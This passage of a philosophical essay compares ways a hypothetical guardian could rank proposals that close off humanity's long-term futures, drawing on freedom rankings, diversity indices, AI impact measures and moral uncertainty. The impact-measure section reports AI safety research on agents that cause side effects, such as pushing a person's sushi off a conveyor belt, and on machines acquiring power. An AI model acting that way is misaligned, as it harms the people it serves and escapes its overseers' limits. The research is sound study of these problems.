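Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, tried a related fix. They call an option *essential* in a set if removing it would reduce freedom. To compare two sets, they combine them, find the essential options in the combined set, and rank higher whichever original set contains more of them. When every option is essential, this is the same as counting options. In other cases the ranking can be circular. In their example, one set beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats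 the first. A guardian using such a ranking might be unable to identify a worst proposal. Puppe and Xu conclude that the ranking needs more information than they had allowed it to use.

Kramer prefers a hybrid measure that starts from the physical extent of a person's options and multiplies it by factors for their worth. Carter (2022), in *Freedom Without Trimmings*, objects that a freedom can have positive value, negative value or neither, and that an evaluative measure recognising all three runs into a paradox. Kramer avoids the paradox by sorting freedoms into only two groups, valuable and not valuable, which Carter finds artificial. Deciding whether dreadful options subtract from the total or add nothing is therefore a technical problem as well as a moral one.

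### How many options are there?

A guardian who only counts options still needs to know which options to count. Hillel Steiner, whose work Carter builds on, measures freedom as the share of a given list of actions that a person is free to take. Pattanaik and Xu's theorem also applies to a given list of options. Neither includes a rule for drawing up the list, so the problem of individuation arises again.

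Suppose a biologist points out that b, the future alongside wild nature, could take ten forms, depending on which regions stay wild. The list now has fifteen futures, and X closes ten of them. Someone else may feel that a1 to a4 are one future. The original list would then have three entries, and Y would close none.

| Description of the futures | Total | Closed by X | Closed by Y | Closed by Z |
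|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 6 | 1 (17%) | 3 (50%) | 1 (17%) |
| b as ten variants | 15 | 10 (67%) | 3 (20%) | 1 (7%) |
| a1 to a4 as one future | 3 | 1 (33%) | 0 (0%) | 1 (33%) |

The world is the same in all three rows. On the original list Y is the worst proposal, on the biologist's list X is, and on the shortest list Y does no harm. A campaigner against Z could presumably make it the worst by describing a hundred kinds of digital civilisation. Since the guardian's decisions would bind everyone for centuries, people would have strong reason to fight over the list.

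Many features of a future vary continuously, such as the share of the Earth's surface left wild, so each future contains infinitely many variants, and dividing every future equally finely can't make the count fairer. Pattanaik and Xu later extended their approach to infinite sets, and Barberà and colleagues give volume as an example of a measure that meets the new conditions. However, volume depends on the choice of scale. Suppose a nature reserve will be a square with sides of up to 200 km, and a scheme would limit them to 100 km. The scheme closes half of the options if they are measured by length of side, but three-quarters if they are measured by area. A single isolated future, with no range of variants around it, has zero volume on any such scale, so the guardian could let it go without reducing the total volume.

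Carter measures a person's freedom by the extent of the physical changes she can make to the world. Robert Sugden asked in 2003 why physics should set the scale, when a biologist or an artist would describe change quite differently. He concluded that nobody can measure opportunity in the way that Mill's reasons for valuing it require, because people might yet invent new ways of living and any measure favours some of these over others.

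Carter answers by separating three properties. A measure is *value-free* if its definition contains no ethical terms. It is *value-neutral*, in his sense, to the degree that it does not imply that one ethical position in some range is better than another. It is *value-independent* if people can justify using it without appealing to ethics. He claims only that the measure of freedom should be value-free, and he is willing to give ethical reasons for basing it on physics. Garnett thinks this reply is broadly sound, because the reasons for valuing opportunity can also help us decide what counts as an opportunity.

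That may be enough for political philosophers, who can debate their reasons for as long as they like. But the guardian still faces the circle of justification described in the last section, because justifying a formula takes an ethical argument even when the formula contains no ethical terms.

Physical extent also may not give sensible answers. Carter hoped it would explain why a choice of twenty-one washing powders is not three times as good as a choice of seven. Once you can buy one brand, you can wash your clothes, so a second brand adds little more than the act of taking a different box off the shelf. Kramer pointed out that Carter's formula counts the washing again with each brand, and Carter conceded that the formula was at fault. Garnett adds that a list of fifty different wines offers more variety than a list of fifty merlots, though the physical consequences of drinking them are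 much the same.

Ronen Shnayderman argued in 2016 that fixing the formula would not help. He says the variety of a set of options depends on whether they differ *significantly*, and significance is a matter of value, so a purely physical theory cannot capture it. His objection seems especially strong for distant futures. A civilisation of conscious digital minds and one of computers that feel nothing might fill the same buildings and use the same amount of electricity. Someone who holds T3 would think the difference between them enormous, but they might score almost the same on a physical measure.

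### Measures for machines

AI researchers have faced a smaller version of the guardian's problem. A robot crossing a room may knock over a vase, and no programmer can list in advance everything it should leave alone. Between 2005 and about 2020, several groups tried to write a general formula for options gained or lost.

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed *empowerment* in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence the state it ends up in:

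empowerment = the largest possible value of I(actions; resulting states)

Here I is mutual information, which is how much you learn about the resulting state, in bits, from knowing which actions the agent took. The "largest possible value" is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions, and engineers call this quantity channel capacity. If every course of action has one certain result, the formula becomes much simpler:

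empowerment = log₂(number of different states the agent can reach)

Empowerment here is a count of options on a logarithmic scale. If humanity is the agent and the six futures are the states, empowerment starts at log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. It falls to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, after X or Z. After Y it falls by one bit, to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. This is the ranking that Pattanaik and Xu called naive.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, proposed *relative reachability* with colleagues in 2018. They began by scoring how easily an agent can get from its current state to another state x:

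reachability of x = γ^(number of steps needed to reach x)

γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a state that the agent can never reach scores 0. The penalty for an act compares the world after the act with the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing:

penalty = average over all states x of max(0, reachability of x after inaction − reachability of x after the act)

If γ is 0.9 and mending a broken vase takes ten steps, the reachability of the original state falls from 1 to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. So the robot has a reason to avoid breaking the vase even if it can mend it.

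In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna described her tests, including one in a simulated room where a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck for good, and a longer route leaves it movable. A simple test of reversibility gives the same result for both routes, because neither lets the agent restore the exact starting position. Relative reachability distinguishes them, because a box in the corner puts many more states out of reach.

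In another test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who is about to eat it. Eating the sushi makes every state in which it still exists unreachable, so an agent rewarded for keeping states reachable has a reason to push it off the belt and leave the person hungry. Krakovna says empowerment has this fault when used to limit side effects. The comparison with inaction removes the fault, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. A plain count also ignores why an option is missing. In an example from Barberà and colleagues, a career in football counts as one lost option whether a racist law or a physical handicap rules it out.

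A guardian that simply maximised open options would be a similar menace, because it would keep stopping people from doing ordinary things such as eating lunch. The comparison with inaction suits a body that has only a veto, though Krakovna warns that "doing nothing" is hard to define outside a toy environment. If we treat each future as a state and set γ at 1, the penalties in the six-futures example are 1/6 for X, 3/6 for Y and 1/6 for Z, which matches the earlier count.

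Alexander Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals in a measure called *attainable utility*:

penalty = average over a set of goals of |best score attainable after the act − best score attainable after inaction|

The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. This is deliberate because a machine that suddenly becomes much better at pursuing all sorts of goals has probably acquired a worrying amount of power.

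The ranking then depends on which goals we consider. Suppose we pick goals at random, so that each goal gives every future an independent random score between 0 and 1. The best of n scores is n/(n + 1) on average. Either X or Z would lower this average from 6/7 to 5/6, while Y would lower it to 3/4, a drop 4.5 times as large. Random goals therefore give the same ranking as counting options.

The goals can instead be the three moral theories. X lowers the best score on T2 by 5 points, Z lowers the best score on T3 by 7, and neither affects the other theories. The penalties are then about 1.67 for X, 2.33 for Z and zero for Y. This is much closer to what people in the example care about, although giving Z a larger penalty than X assumes that a point on T2 is worth the same as a point on T3, which nobody has shown. The formula is unchanged, but choosing the new goals meant bringing in views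 about value.

### Whether a useful measure can avoid values

By the time of the AXRP interview, Krakovna thought it was probably impossible to build an impact measure that was both value-agnostic and useful, a point she credited to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. She had explained in written discussions that the main difficulty is that most of what changes in the real world, such as heat, draughts and the positions of air molecules, interests no one. An average over all physical states would give the vase almost no weight compared with the air molecules. A robot designed not to perceive the air would avoid this problem, but it would also miss a leak of poisonous gas.

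Turner thought this criticism misunderstood his measure, which compares an agent's ability to pursue goals instead of comparing states of the world. Power helps with nearly every goal, including pointless ones. An act that greatly changes the agent's power should therefore produce a large penalty even if the goals on the list are arbitrary.

This is a good reply if the danger is a machine taking over the electricity grid. It helps less with the energy scheme that ends wild nature. That scheme might well leave humanity better able to achieve most randomly chosen goals, because energy is useful for nearly everything. Under the penalty, this would count as a gain in power, and the end of wild nature would have little effect on the average.

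Krakovna agrees with Armstrong that such a measure needs some human preferences but not all of them. She thinks the preferences could enter through how the measure describes states, or as weights on the reachable options. She is unsure whether this would be much easier than teaching a machine human values in general. One advantage is that people could inspect the part of the machine's instructions that limits its impact.

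She has also suggested that a machine might infer some preferences from the current state of the world. For example, a vase still standing in a busy room is a sign that people have been careful with it. A guardian that used this method would have a conservative bias. It could find plenty of evidence, such as national parks, that people care about wild nature, but very little that they care about digital minds, because no one has yet had the chance to look after any.

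More recent work measures the options of people instead of machines. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines human power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The measure accounts for what people know about the AI system's actions and what they expect from each other. The paper then combines power across people and over time into an objective for the system. The hope is that such a system would follow orders, share resources fairly and avoid irreversible changes without separate instructions.

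*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the approach and lists what the older idea of empowerment leaves out: the limits of human rationality, whether people attain their goals, and how to add up the power of several people. Accounting for these is an improvement. For example, a person who could in theory reach a thousand states but does not know how is not very powerful. The approach also seems more neutral than a list of futures, since it does not require anyone to say which goals are good.

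But the measure still depends on value judgments, as the word "fair" in the paper's title suggests. Someone has to decide how much one person's gain in power can make up for another's loss. The conditions that guide this choice resemble those of welfare theory, the branch of economics that studies how to combine different people's interests. Users must also supply the model of human behaviour behind the measure.

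Applying a measure of human power to the six futures would also require a list of possible goals. X defeats one goal if "live alongside wild nature" is a single entry on that list, and ten if each of the biologist's ten variants has its own entry.

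## Weighting options by how different they are

Counting options gave the wrong answer about Y, the treaty on a single first destination, because three near-copies of a surviving future counted as three separate losses. One fix is to give near-duplicates little weight and unusual options a lot. The guardian would then rank proposals by how much variety they destroy, which it might seem able to do without judging which futures are good.

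Biologists have a similar problem when they compare ecosystems. One of their most common indices, adapted from Claude Shannon's measure of entropy, uses only each species' share of all living individuals. *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Bervoets and Gravel, 2006) points out that this index rates a world split equally between two species of fly as highly as one split equally between chimpanzees and seahorses. Since about 1990, economists have been building measures that can distinguish these worlds. The simplest need only a yes-or-no judgement about each pair of options, while others need a ranking of the pairs or an exact distance between the options in each pair.

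### Similar or not similar

In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu proposed their own replacement for counting options. Their method measures a set's diversity by the smallest number of groups its options can be sorted into, where all the options in a group must be similar to each other.

In the six-futures example, a1 to a4 form one group, while b (life alongside wild nature) and c (digital minds) each form their own, so the set scores 3. X, the energy scheme, removes b and lowers the score to 2. Z, the ban on digital minds, removes c and also lowers the score to 2. Y leaves a1, b and c, one from each group, so the score stays at 3.

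Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, set out the axioms behind this rule. The first is that all sets containing a single option are equally diverse, as in the counting theorem. The second is that adding an option to a group of similar ones increases diversity only if the new option differs from at least one of them. This rule is the only one that satisfies both axioms and a more technical condition on merging sets.

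The weakness of a yes-or-no judgement is that it can't capture degrees of similarity. Van Hees objects that a blue train and a red bus count as no less diverse than a blue train and a glass of red wine. Borderline judgements also affect the result too much. Suppose someone calls b and c similar because human beings settle no other star in either. The six futures then form only two groups, and closing only b or only c leaves both groups open, so X and Z now count as harmless.

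### The most different pair

Bervoets and Gravel allow for degrees of difference but doubt that anyone can put exact numbers on them. Most biologists would probably agree that a chimpanzee differs more from a bee than a trout does from a salmon, but they are unlikely to agree that it differs exactly twice as much. Bervoets and Gravel's measure therefore needs only a ranking of pairs by how dissimilar they are.

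Three axioms then lead to a single rule:

- Sets of two options rank in the same order as the pairs themselves.
- Adding options never reduces diversity.
- If a set is at least as diverse as B and C together, B and D together, and C and D together, it is at least as diverse as all three combined.

The resulting rule, the *maxi-max* criterion, compares sets by their most dissimilar pair and ignores everything else. If walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar ways to travel, adding a car and a bicycle to those two options doesn't increase diversity. Bervoets and Gravel admit that this is counterintuitive. Breaking ties by the next most dissimilar pair would help in this case, but the most dissimilar pair would still outweigh any number of moderate differences.

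The economist Marlies Ahlert accepted a similar result for free speech, because she thought that freedom of speech depends largely on which extreme opinions people may express. Van Hees replies that, on this view, a country that bans only far-right opinions would have less freedom of speech than one that permits only the two extremes.

The rule is plainly unsafe for the guardian. If b and c are the most dissimilar pair, then {b, c} counts as just as diverse as all six futures, and an act that closed every route to the stars would count as no loss.

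### Distances and the order of adding

To trade one large difference against many small ones, we need numbers. The economist Martin Weitzman showed how to use them. Weitzman (1991), in *On Diversity*, builds up the value of a collection from the distances between pairs of its members. In the simplest version we start with one option and add the rest one at a time:

diversity added by x = distance from x to the nearest option already in the set

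Suppose any two of the space futures are 0.1 apart, each of them is 8 from b, and c is 10 from everything else. Starting with a1, the other three space futures add 0.1 each, b adds 8 and c adds 10, for a total of 18.3. Closing b lowers the total by 8, and closing c lowers it by 10. Closing a2, a3 and a4 together lowers it by only 0.3, so near-duplicates now count for very little, as they should.

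But the simple version can give different totals depending on the order in which we add the options. Take three options with x and z 1 apart, x and y 2 apart, and y and z 3 apart. If we start with x and add y and then z, the total is 2 + 1 = 3. If we start with y and add z and then x, it is 3 + 1 = 4. The order makes no difference only if, among any three options, the two largest distances are equal. The distances between the six futures meet this condition, and so do distances on a simple family tree, where two species that split recently are equally far from a third that branched off earlier. But genetic distances need not meet it, as Nehring and Puppe (2003) point out in *Diversity and dissimilarity in lines and hierarchies*.

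Bossert and colleagues describe a procedure that sets the order in which options are removed. Each step removes the option closest to its nearest neighbour, using the next-nearest distances to break ties, and records the distance to that neighbour. In their example with four options, the recorded distances are 1, 2 and 4, which add up to a diversity of 7. The result always matches that of a more general formula that Weitzman had defined less directly.

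### Gustafsson's expected compromise

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson turned distances into a measure of choice in *Freedom of Choice and Expected Compromise* (2010). Imagine drawing one possible option at random and then having to settle for the most similar option on offer. The distance between the two is the compromise:

expected compromise = average, over all possible options, of the distance to the nearest option still open

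A set offers more freedom of choice when this average is smaller. The average is zero while all six futures are open. After X, anyone who draws b must accept a future 8 away, so the average is 8/6, or 1.33. After Z it is 10/6, or 1.67, and after Y it is 0.3/6, or 0.05.

This average is attractive because it measures how far people would have to compromise. But it depends on the list of possible options, so the problem of individuation comes back. If the biologist again describes b as ten variants, X leaves ten of the fifteen possible futures without a close substitute, and the expected compromise becomes 80/15, or 5.33. For Z it falls to 10/15, or 0.67. X was slightly less harmful than Z before, and now it is eight times as harmful. Weitzman's measure is much less affected. If the ten variants are 0.1 apart, the loss from X rises only from 8 to 8.9.

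Gustafsson's random draw need not give every description an equal chance. A later section discusses spreading credence over kinds of future instead. He also offers a version of the measure that accounts for the options' values, but a guardian could use it only if it already knew those values.

### Van Hees's difficulties

Pattanaik and Xu doubted their independence axiom, and van Hees tried to repair it while keeping the rest of their theorem. In his version, when we add the same option to two sets that offer equal freedom, the set further from the new option gains more. If one set already offers more freedom and is at least as far from the new option as the other, it still offers more after the addition.

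To apply this, we need to measure how far an option is from a set, which is usually its distance from the nearest member. For example, suppose a holiday in Greece could last one, two, three or four weeks, and {1, 3} means a choice between one week and three.

- {1} ~ {4}, because neither offers a choice.
- Add 3 to both. It is two weeks from 1 but only one week from 4, so {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}.
- Add 2 to both. It is one week from the nearest member of each set, so the lead survives, and {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.

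If we start again and add 2 before 3, the same reasoning gives {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2} and then {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}, which contradicts the earlier result. Measuring distance to the furthest member also leads to a contradiction, as does using a weighted mixture of the nearest and furthest distances if there are five evenly spaced options and the axiom is slightly stronger.

Each of these definitions leaves out some of the distances. Adding up all the distances avoids the contradiction but overrates near-copies. Suppose a travel agent offers holidays of 10 and 30 days and could add one of 20 days or one of 9. The distances from 20 to the existing holidays add up to 20, while those from 9 add up to 22, so by this measure the 9-day holiday would increase freedom more. To prevent this, Van Hees considers an axiom that a near-copy never adds more freedom than an option clearly different from everything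 on offer. But this axiom contradicts the principle that the more distant addition always adds more, whether distance is measured by the sum or the average.

So we can't keep all these plausible conditions. Bossert and colleagues use a weaker independence axiom, which applies only when the new option is the least distinctive member of the enlarged set. Their procedure scores {1, 3} at 2 and {3, 4} at 1. Including the two-week holiday raises both scores to 3. It adds 1 to {1, 3}, where it fills a gap, and 2 to {3, 4}, where it extends the range.

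This is a sensible way out, but the two-week holiday would add only 1 to {3}, so it adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Nehring and Puppe object in their handbook chapter *Diversity* that a new option should add less variety as a set grows.

### Adding up attributes

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe begin with the features of options and derive distances from them. In *A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe, 2002), the diversity of a set is the sum of the values of all the attributes that at least one member has:

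diversity of S = sum of λ(A) over every attribute A that some member of S has

Here λ(A) is the weight of attribute A, which can't be negative. An attribute counts once, however many members have it.

The handbook chapter uses whales, rhinoceroses and sharks as an example. Suppose "being a mammal" and "being a fish" each have a weight of 4, and each species' remaining features have a total weight of 3. Each species alone scores 7. A whale and a shark together score 14, but a whale and a rhinoceros score only 10, because they share "being a mammal", which counts once.

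We can give a weight of 10 each to space settlement, wild nature and digital minds, and 0.1 to the individual features of each future. All six futures together then score 30.6. X loses wild nature and b's own features, which lowers the score by 10.1. Z also lowers it by 10.1. Y loses only the individual features of three space futures, which lowers it by 0.3.

Attributes can also reveal differences that distances miss. Nehring and Puppe give an example with objects that have four yes-or-no characteristics, written as strings of 0s and 1s. In {0000, 0011, 1010, 0110}, any two members differ in exactly two places, and the same is true of {0000, 0011, 1010, 1001}. A measure based on pairwise distances must therefore rate the two sets equally. But the first set offers more variety, because it includes both values in every place, while every member of the second has 0 in the second place. The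 simple version of Weitzman's method is exactly right when attributes are nested, as "mammal" is within "vertebrate", but it can fail when they overlap, as "mammal" and "ocean-living" do.

The handbook chapter also explains why near-duplicates can be worth saving, which a guardian could easily overlook. Because all rhinoceros species are endangered, any one of them might become the last animal with their shared features. The expected benefit of saving a species is therefore the sum of the weights of its attributes, each multiplied by the probability that no other survivor has that attribute.

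The same reasoning makes Y somewhat worse than it looked. Suppose each destination has an independent one-in-ten chance of proving uninhabitable. With four destinations open, the chance that all of them fail is 1 in 10,000. Under Y, which leaves only one open, it is 1 in 10. This raises the expected loss from Y from 0.3 to about 1.3. Near-duplicates are therefore useful as spares, though the expected loss from Y is still far below that from X or Z.

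Judging proposals separately can mislead the guardian too. Suppose we add an attribute with a weight of 4, "leaving other star systems untouched", which only b and c have. X alone still causes a loss of 10.1, since c still has the attribute, and Z alone causes the same loss. Together they cause a loss of 24.2. Whichever proposal comes second therefore adds a loss of 14.1, so the guardian's verdict on a proposal may depend on what it has already allowed.

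### Where similarity comes from

All these measures start from judgements of similarity. In *Knowing and Guessing* (1969), the physicist Satosi Watanabe showed why we can't get these judgements just by counting shared properties. His "ugly duckling theorem" is that if all possible properties count equally, any two different things have as many in common as any other two, so an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

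A small count shows why. Identify each property with the set of things that have it, and consider only a1, a2 and c. There are eight possible properties:

| Number of futures with the property | Which futures have it |
|---|---|
| None | – |
| One | a1; a2; c |
| Two | a1 and a2; a1 and c; a2 and c |
| Three | a1, a2 and c |

The near-duplicates a1 and a2 share two properties, one that only they have and one that all three futures have. But a1 and c also share two. With six futures there are 64 possible properties, and every pair shares 16.

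With equal weights, the attribute measure would therefore rank proposals only by how many futures they leave open. In Nehring and Puppe's framework, any set of objects defines a possible attribute. If each of the 63 attributes that at least one future has gets a weight of 1, the six futures together score 63. X or Z lowers the score to 62, and Y lowers it to 56, so Y is the worst proposal, as it is when the guardian counts futures.

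Arguably, many of these properties are artificial, since nobody would normally group a first destination with a digital civilisation. Nehring and Puppe similarly regard "is a mammal and lives in the ocean" as a natural attribute but "is a mammal or lives in the ocean" as an artificial one. Excluding artificial attributes is reasonable and makes the list much shorter, but we still have to decide how much each remaining attribute counts.

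The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) with the example of luggage at an airport. A spectator may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. Goodman thought that once we have said in what respects two things are alike and how much each respect matters, calling them similar adds little.

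Nehring and Puppe acknowledge this. Their list contains the features "deemed relevant" in a given context, and they call choosing the weights a "complex task", partly because there are so many of them. Six futures require 63 weights, compared with at most 30 dissimilarities even if we count each direction separately. In their model of conservation policy, the diversity function represents the intrinsic value people put on the survival of species. They also cite the economist Stefan Baumgärtner's argument that measuring diversity presupposes some value judgement. The 2002 paper asks whether theory can help Noah construct his preferences. It can help him make them consistent, but he has to start with some preferences of his own.

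Bossert and colleagues suggest that similarity can rest on objective judgement or social norms. For example, we can compare two political parties by their positions on important issues such as taxes, education and defence. This works well when people agree on which issues are important, but otherwise they will disagree about which issues to compare.

The choice of attributes can matter even in small cases. Ammann and Puppe (2025), in *Preference diversity*, compare eight sets of attributes for measuring the diversity of opinion in a group. Suppose three committee members rank three candidates as abc, acb and cab, and a fourth member joins who ranks them cba. The newcomer adds no diversity if only first choices count, because one member already ranks c first, but adds some if every comparison between two candidates counts, because nobody else ranks b above a. Ammann and Puppe say that the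 suitable model depends on the application and context.

### Distances from biology and physics

The best reply for the guardian is that scientists can measure how different the options are. A geneticist can compare the genomes of two similar-looking frogs without any opinion about the good life, and may find that the frogs belong to very different lineages. This information is useful, and people with different values can all accept it.

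Even within biology, someone has to choose what to compare. A whale is closer to a rhinoceros by ancestry but closer to a shark by habitat. Nehring and Puppe note that biologists can base diversity on genes, bodily form, ecological function or evolutionary history. A conservationist who wants to preserve ecosystems may care most about function, while one who wants to preserve the record of evolution will care more about ancestry, and genetic evidence can't show that either has the wrong priorities.

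The choice of measure matters far more for the six futures. Digital minds have no genome, so losing c would count as no loss under a genetic measure, while losing b could remove a huge variety of living things. A guardian who adopted this measure would in effect side with T2, which puts living nature first.

We could instead measure how far apart in space civilisations end up, which is entirely objective and applies to every future. But a1 and a2 could lead to settlements many light years apart, while b and c might both be on Earth. Y would again look like the worst proposal, and X and Z would seem to lose almost nothing. We would probably reject this scale because location seems unimportant, and Shnayderman thought no physical measure could replace that sort of value judgement.

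Bervoets and Gravel suggest looking to people's preferences for the source of dissimilarity. Perhaps a car and a bicycle seem more different than two similar cars because most travellers would notice a bigger change in satisfaction if they switched between them. We could do the same with the moral theories in the example by taking the difference between each theory's scores for two futures and adding up these differences. On this scale the space futures are 0 apart, b is 12 from the nearest of them, and c is 16 from the nearest. Y becomes harmless and Z becomes worse than X. However, this method uses the theories' values and, like the attainable-utility penalties, compares points across theories.

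### Wild nature against digital minds

The attribute measure is still much better than counting. People who disagree about nearly everything else can agree that the choice of first star matters little, and all three theories in the example score a1 to a4 equally. Y stays nearly harmless as long as the individual features of the space futures have tiny weights.

This agreement doesn't help with X and Z. The table shows the loss from each proposal under three sets of weights. In all three, each future's individual features have a weight of 0.1, and every option is certain to remain available until someone closes it.

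| Weights for space settlement, wild nature and digital minds | Cost of X | Cost of Y | Cost of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10.1 | 0.3 | 10.1 |
| 10, 20, 5 | 20.1 | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| 10, 5, 20 | 5.1 | 0.3 | 20.1 |

X is worse than Z exactly when wild nature has more weight than digital minds. The weight of space settlement doesn't affect the comparison, because a1 survives every proposal. Setting the other two weights equal wouldn't be neutral either, since supporters of T2 and supporters of T3 would both reject it.

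Variety also isn't always worth keeping. Suppose there were a seventh future, a permanent tyranny with forms of suffering found nowhere else. It would be highly distinctive, so a guardian that protected diversity for its own sake would count closing it as a serious loss. We could give its unique features zero weight, but only by judging them worthless, and the formula doesn't allow the negative weights that would make closing it a gain. Bossert and colleagues warn against treating a ranking by diversity as a ranking by desirability.

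Nehring and Puppe mention that their framework can also represent option value. On that reading, the weights of wild nature and digital minds would depend on the guardian's credences in the moral theories that value them, as in the option-value formula.

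## Weighting options by credence in moral theories

The attribute measure can't distinguish X from Z until someone assigns weights to wild nature and digital minds. The guardian could derive those weights from the moral theories people take seriously, counting each theory in proportion to people's credence in it, instead of choosing the weights directly. Losing a future would then count heavily if, on some fairly credible theory, that future is much better than any still open.

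### Kreps's theorem

Suppose Ana has to book a restaurant on Monday for a meal on Friday. She doesn't know whether she will feel like fish or steak, so she prefers a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only fish or only steak, even though she will eat just one of them. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied rankings of option sets that follow this pattern. He assumed that the ranking is complete and transitive, and that it meets two further conditions:

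- A set is at least as good as any of its subsets.
- If adding some options to a set makes no difference, adding them to a larger set that contains the first makes no difference either.

He proved that anyone whose ranking meets these conditions ranks sets as if she had a list of possible future tastes and used this formula:

value of S = sum, over possible tastes, of the score of the best option in S under that taste

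These conditions are more permissive than the ones that led to counting options. Pattanaik and Xu required a second option always to add something, but Kreps allows it to add nothing. Under his second condition, if a2 adds nothing once a1 is available, it also adds nothing to any larger set that includes a1. So the formula can assign no added value to near-duplicates without anyone having to judge how similar they are.

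Nehring and Puppe's attribute measure is a special case. We can treat each attribute as a taste that gives options with the attribute a score of λ and all others 0. The best score in a set is then λ if at least one member has the attribute, and the set's diversity is the sum of these best scores across all attributes. Nehring (1999) had already extended Kreps's approach to people who choose between acts without knowing which option set each act will leave them with. He showed when such people maximise the expected score of the best option they will have.

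### From tastes to theories

To apply this to the long reflection, we replace tastes with moral theories and weight each theory by its credence:

value of S = sum, over theories, of credence in the theory × its score for the best option in S

With all six futures open, each theory's best score is 10, so the set is worth 10. The table shows what is left after each proposal.

| Proposal | Best score on T1 | Best score on T2 | Best score on T3 | Value of what is left | Cost |
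|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (closes b) | 10 | 5 | 10 | 8.50 | 0.30 × 5 = 1.50 |
| Y (closes a2, a3, a4) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.00 | 0 |
| Z (closes c) | 10 | 10 | 3 | 8.95 | 0.15 × 7 = 1.05 |

X is therefore the worst loss, Z is the second worst, and Y does no harm. But if each destination has a one-in-ten chance of being uninhabitable, Y does some harm, because someone who holds T1 might then have to settle for the digital civilisation, which she scores at 6. The expected loss from Y is then about 0.22, still far below that from X or Z.

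This is the most sensible ranking so far. It counts only losses that matter on at least one theory, and it doesn't depend entirely on the theory with the most credence. T1 has more than half of the credence, but closing b or c loses nothing of value on T1, so the ranking depends on the other two theories.

The formula assumes that people will know which theory is right by the time they choose. If they learned nothing, they would have to pick the future with the highest average score. Settling space averages 7.45, living alongside wild nature averages 5.5 and the digital civilisation averages 4.8. They would settle space whatever the guardian did, so neither X nor Z would lower the expected score. Both proposals therefore lower it only because of what people might learn from the reflection.

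### What moral information is worth

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) shows how to value "moral information", which is anything that should change a person's beliefs about a basic moral question, including arguments, intuitions and experiences. The value of such information is the expected value of the decision one would make with it, minus the expected value of the decision one would make without it.

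In the main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. She expects that spending it on malaria prevention would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life. The alternative is a campaign to move hens out of cages. She is 99% sure that this has no moral value, but has a credence of 1% that a better year for one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. In that case, the campaign would be worth 3.8 million healthy human years. Its expected value is therefore 38,000 years, so malaria prevention is the better choice.

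Now suppose she could find out for certain whether the hens' conditions matter. There is a 99% chance that she would learn they don't and would give the money to malaria prevention as before, and a 1% chance that she would switch and gain 3.7 million years. The information is worth 37,000 years, so at her prices she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for it.

Moral inquiry does not give certainty, and the value of the information falls steeply as it becomes less reliable. If the majority view among philosophers is right 90% of the time, learning that view is worth about $2.3 million to her. The value drops to about $300,000 at 75% and to nothing at 70%, because she would then send the money to the same place whatever the majority view turned out to be.

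We can do the same for the six futures. Suppose the reflection ends in favour of the right theory with some probability, and otherwise in favour of either of the other two with equal probability. People update their credences on that verdict and choose the future with the best expected score.

| Chance that the reflection finds the right theory | Cost of X | Cost of Z |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.50 | 1.05 |
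| 80% | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

At 60%, a verdict for T3 would not convince people to give up the stars for a digital civilisation, so they would never use option c and the guardian might as well let it go. On this measure, then, a guardian with little faith in the reflection has little reason to veto anything.

Conversely, closing options reduces the value of reflecting. Perfect moral information is worth 10 − 7.45 = 2.55 while all six futures are open. It is worth 1.05 after X, 1.50 after Z and nothing after both, since settling space would then be the best remaining choice on every theory.

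### Are the credences circular?

A critic will say that this only moves the circularity to another step. The guardian needs credences in moral theories before the long reflection starts, but the reflection is how we are supposed to work out those credences.

The natural reply is that these credences are provisional, like the estimate anyone makes before looking into a question. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of an ice-cream seller who is deciding whether to reserve a stall by the beach and how much to pay for a weather forecast first. He needs a credence about tomorrow's weather to decide, but he doesn't need to know what the weather will be. Similarly, the guardian can say that people currently give T3 a credence of 0.15, and that this is reason enough to protect c until they know more.

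I think this reply answers the objection that the guardian needs the reflection's result. "Grave" now means bad in expectation by the standards people currently find credible, rather than by the standards they will eventually reach, so the definition can be applied without waiting for the reflection. Like the option-value formula, the ranking needs some views about what is valuable, but those views don't have to be settled.

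The credences still need some support. The ice-cream seller can look up how often it has rained on that beach in previous summers, but nobody has a record of how often moral theories like T2 have turned out to be true. MacAskill and colleagues set aside the question of which credences people ought to have, and list it at the end of the book among the topics that need more work.

Small disagreements about credence can change the ranking. X is worse than Z only if the credence in T2 is more than 1.4 times the credence in T3. Someone who gives T2 0.25 and T3 0.20 would put the loss from X at 1.25 and the loss from Z at 1.40. The guardian could use ranges instead of exact numbers, which MacAskill and colleagues think would suit their account equally well. If the credence in T2 is between 0.25 and 0.35, and the credence in T3 is between 0.10 and 0.20, the loss from X is between 1.25 and 1.75 and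 the loss from Z is between 0.70 and 1.40. These ranges overlap, so the guardian can't be certain which is worse, but it can say that both are worse than Y.

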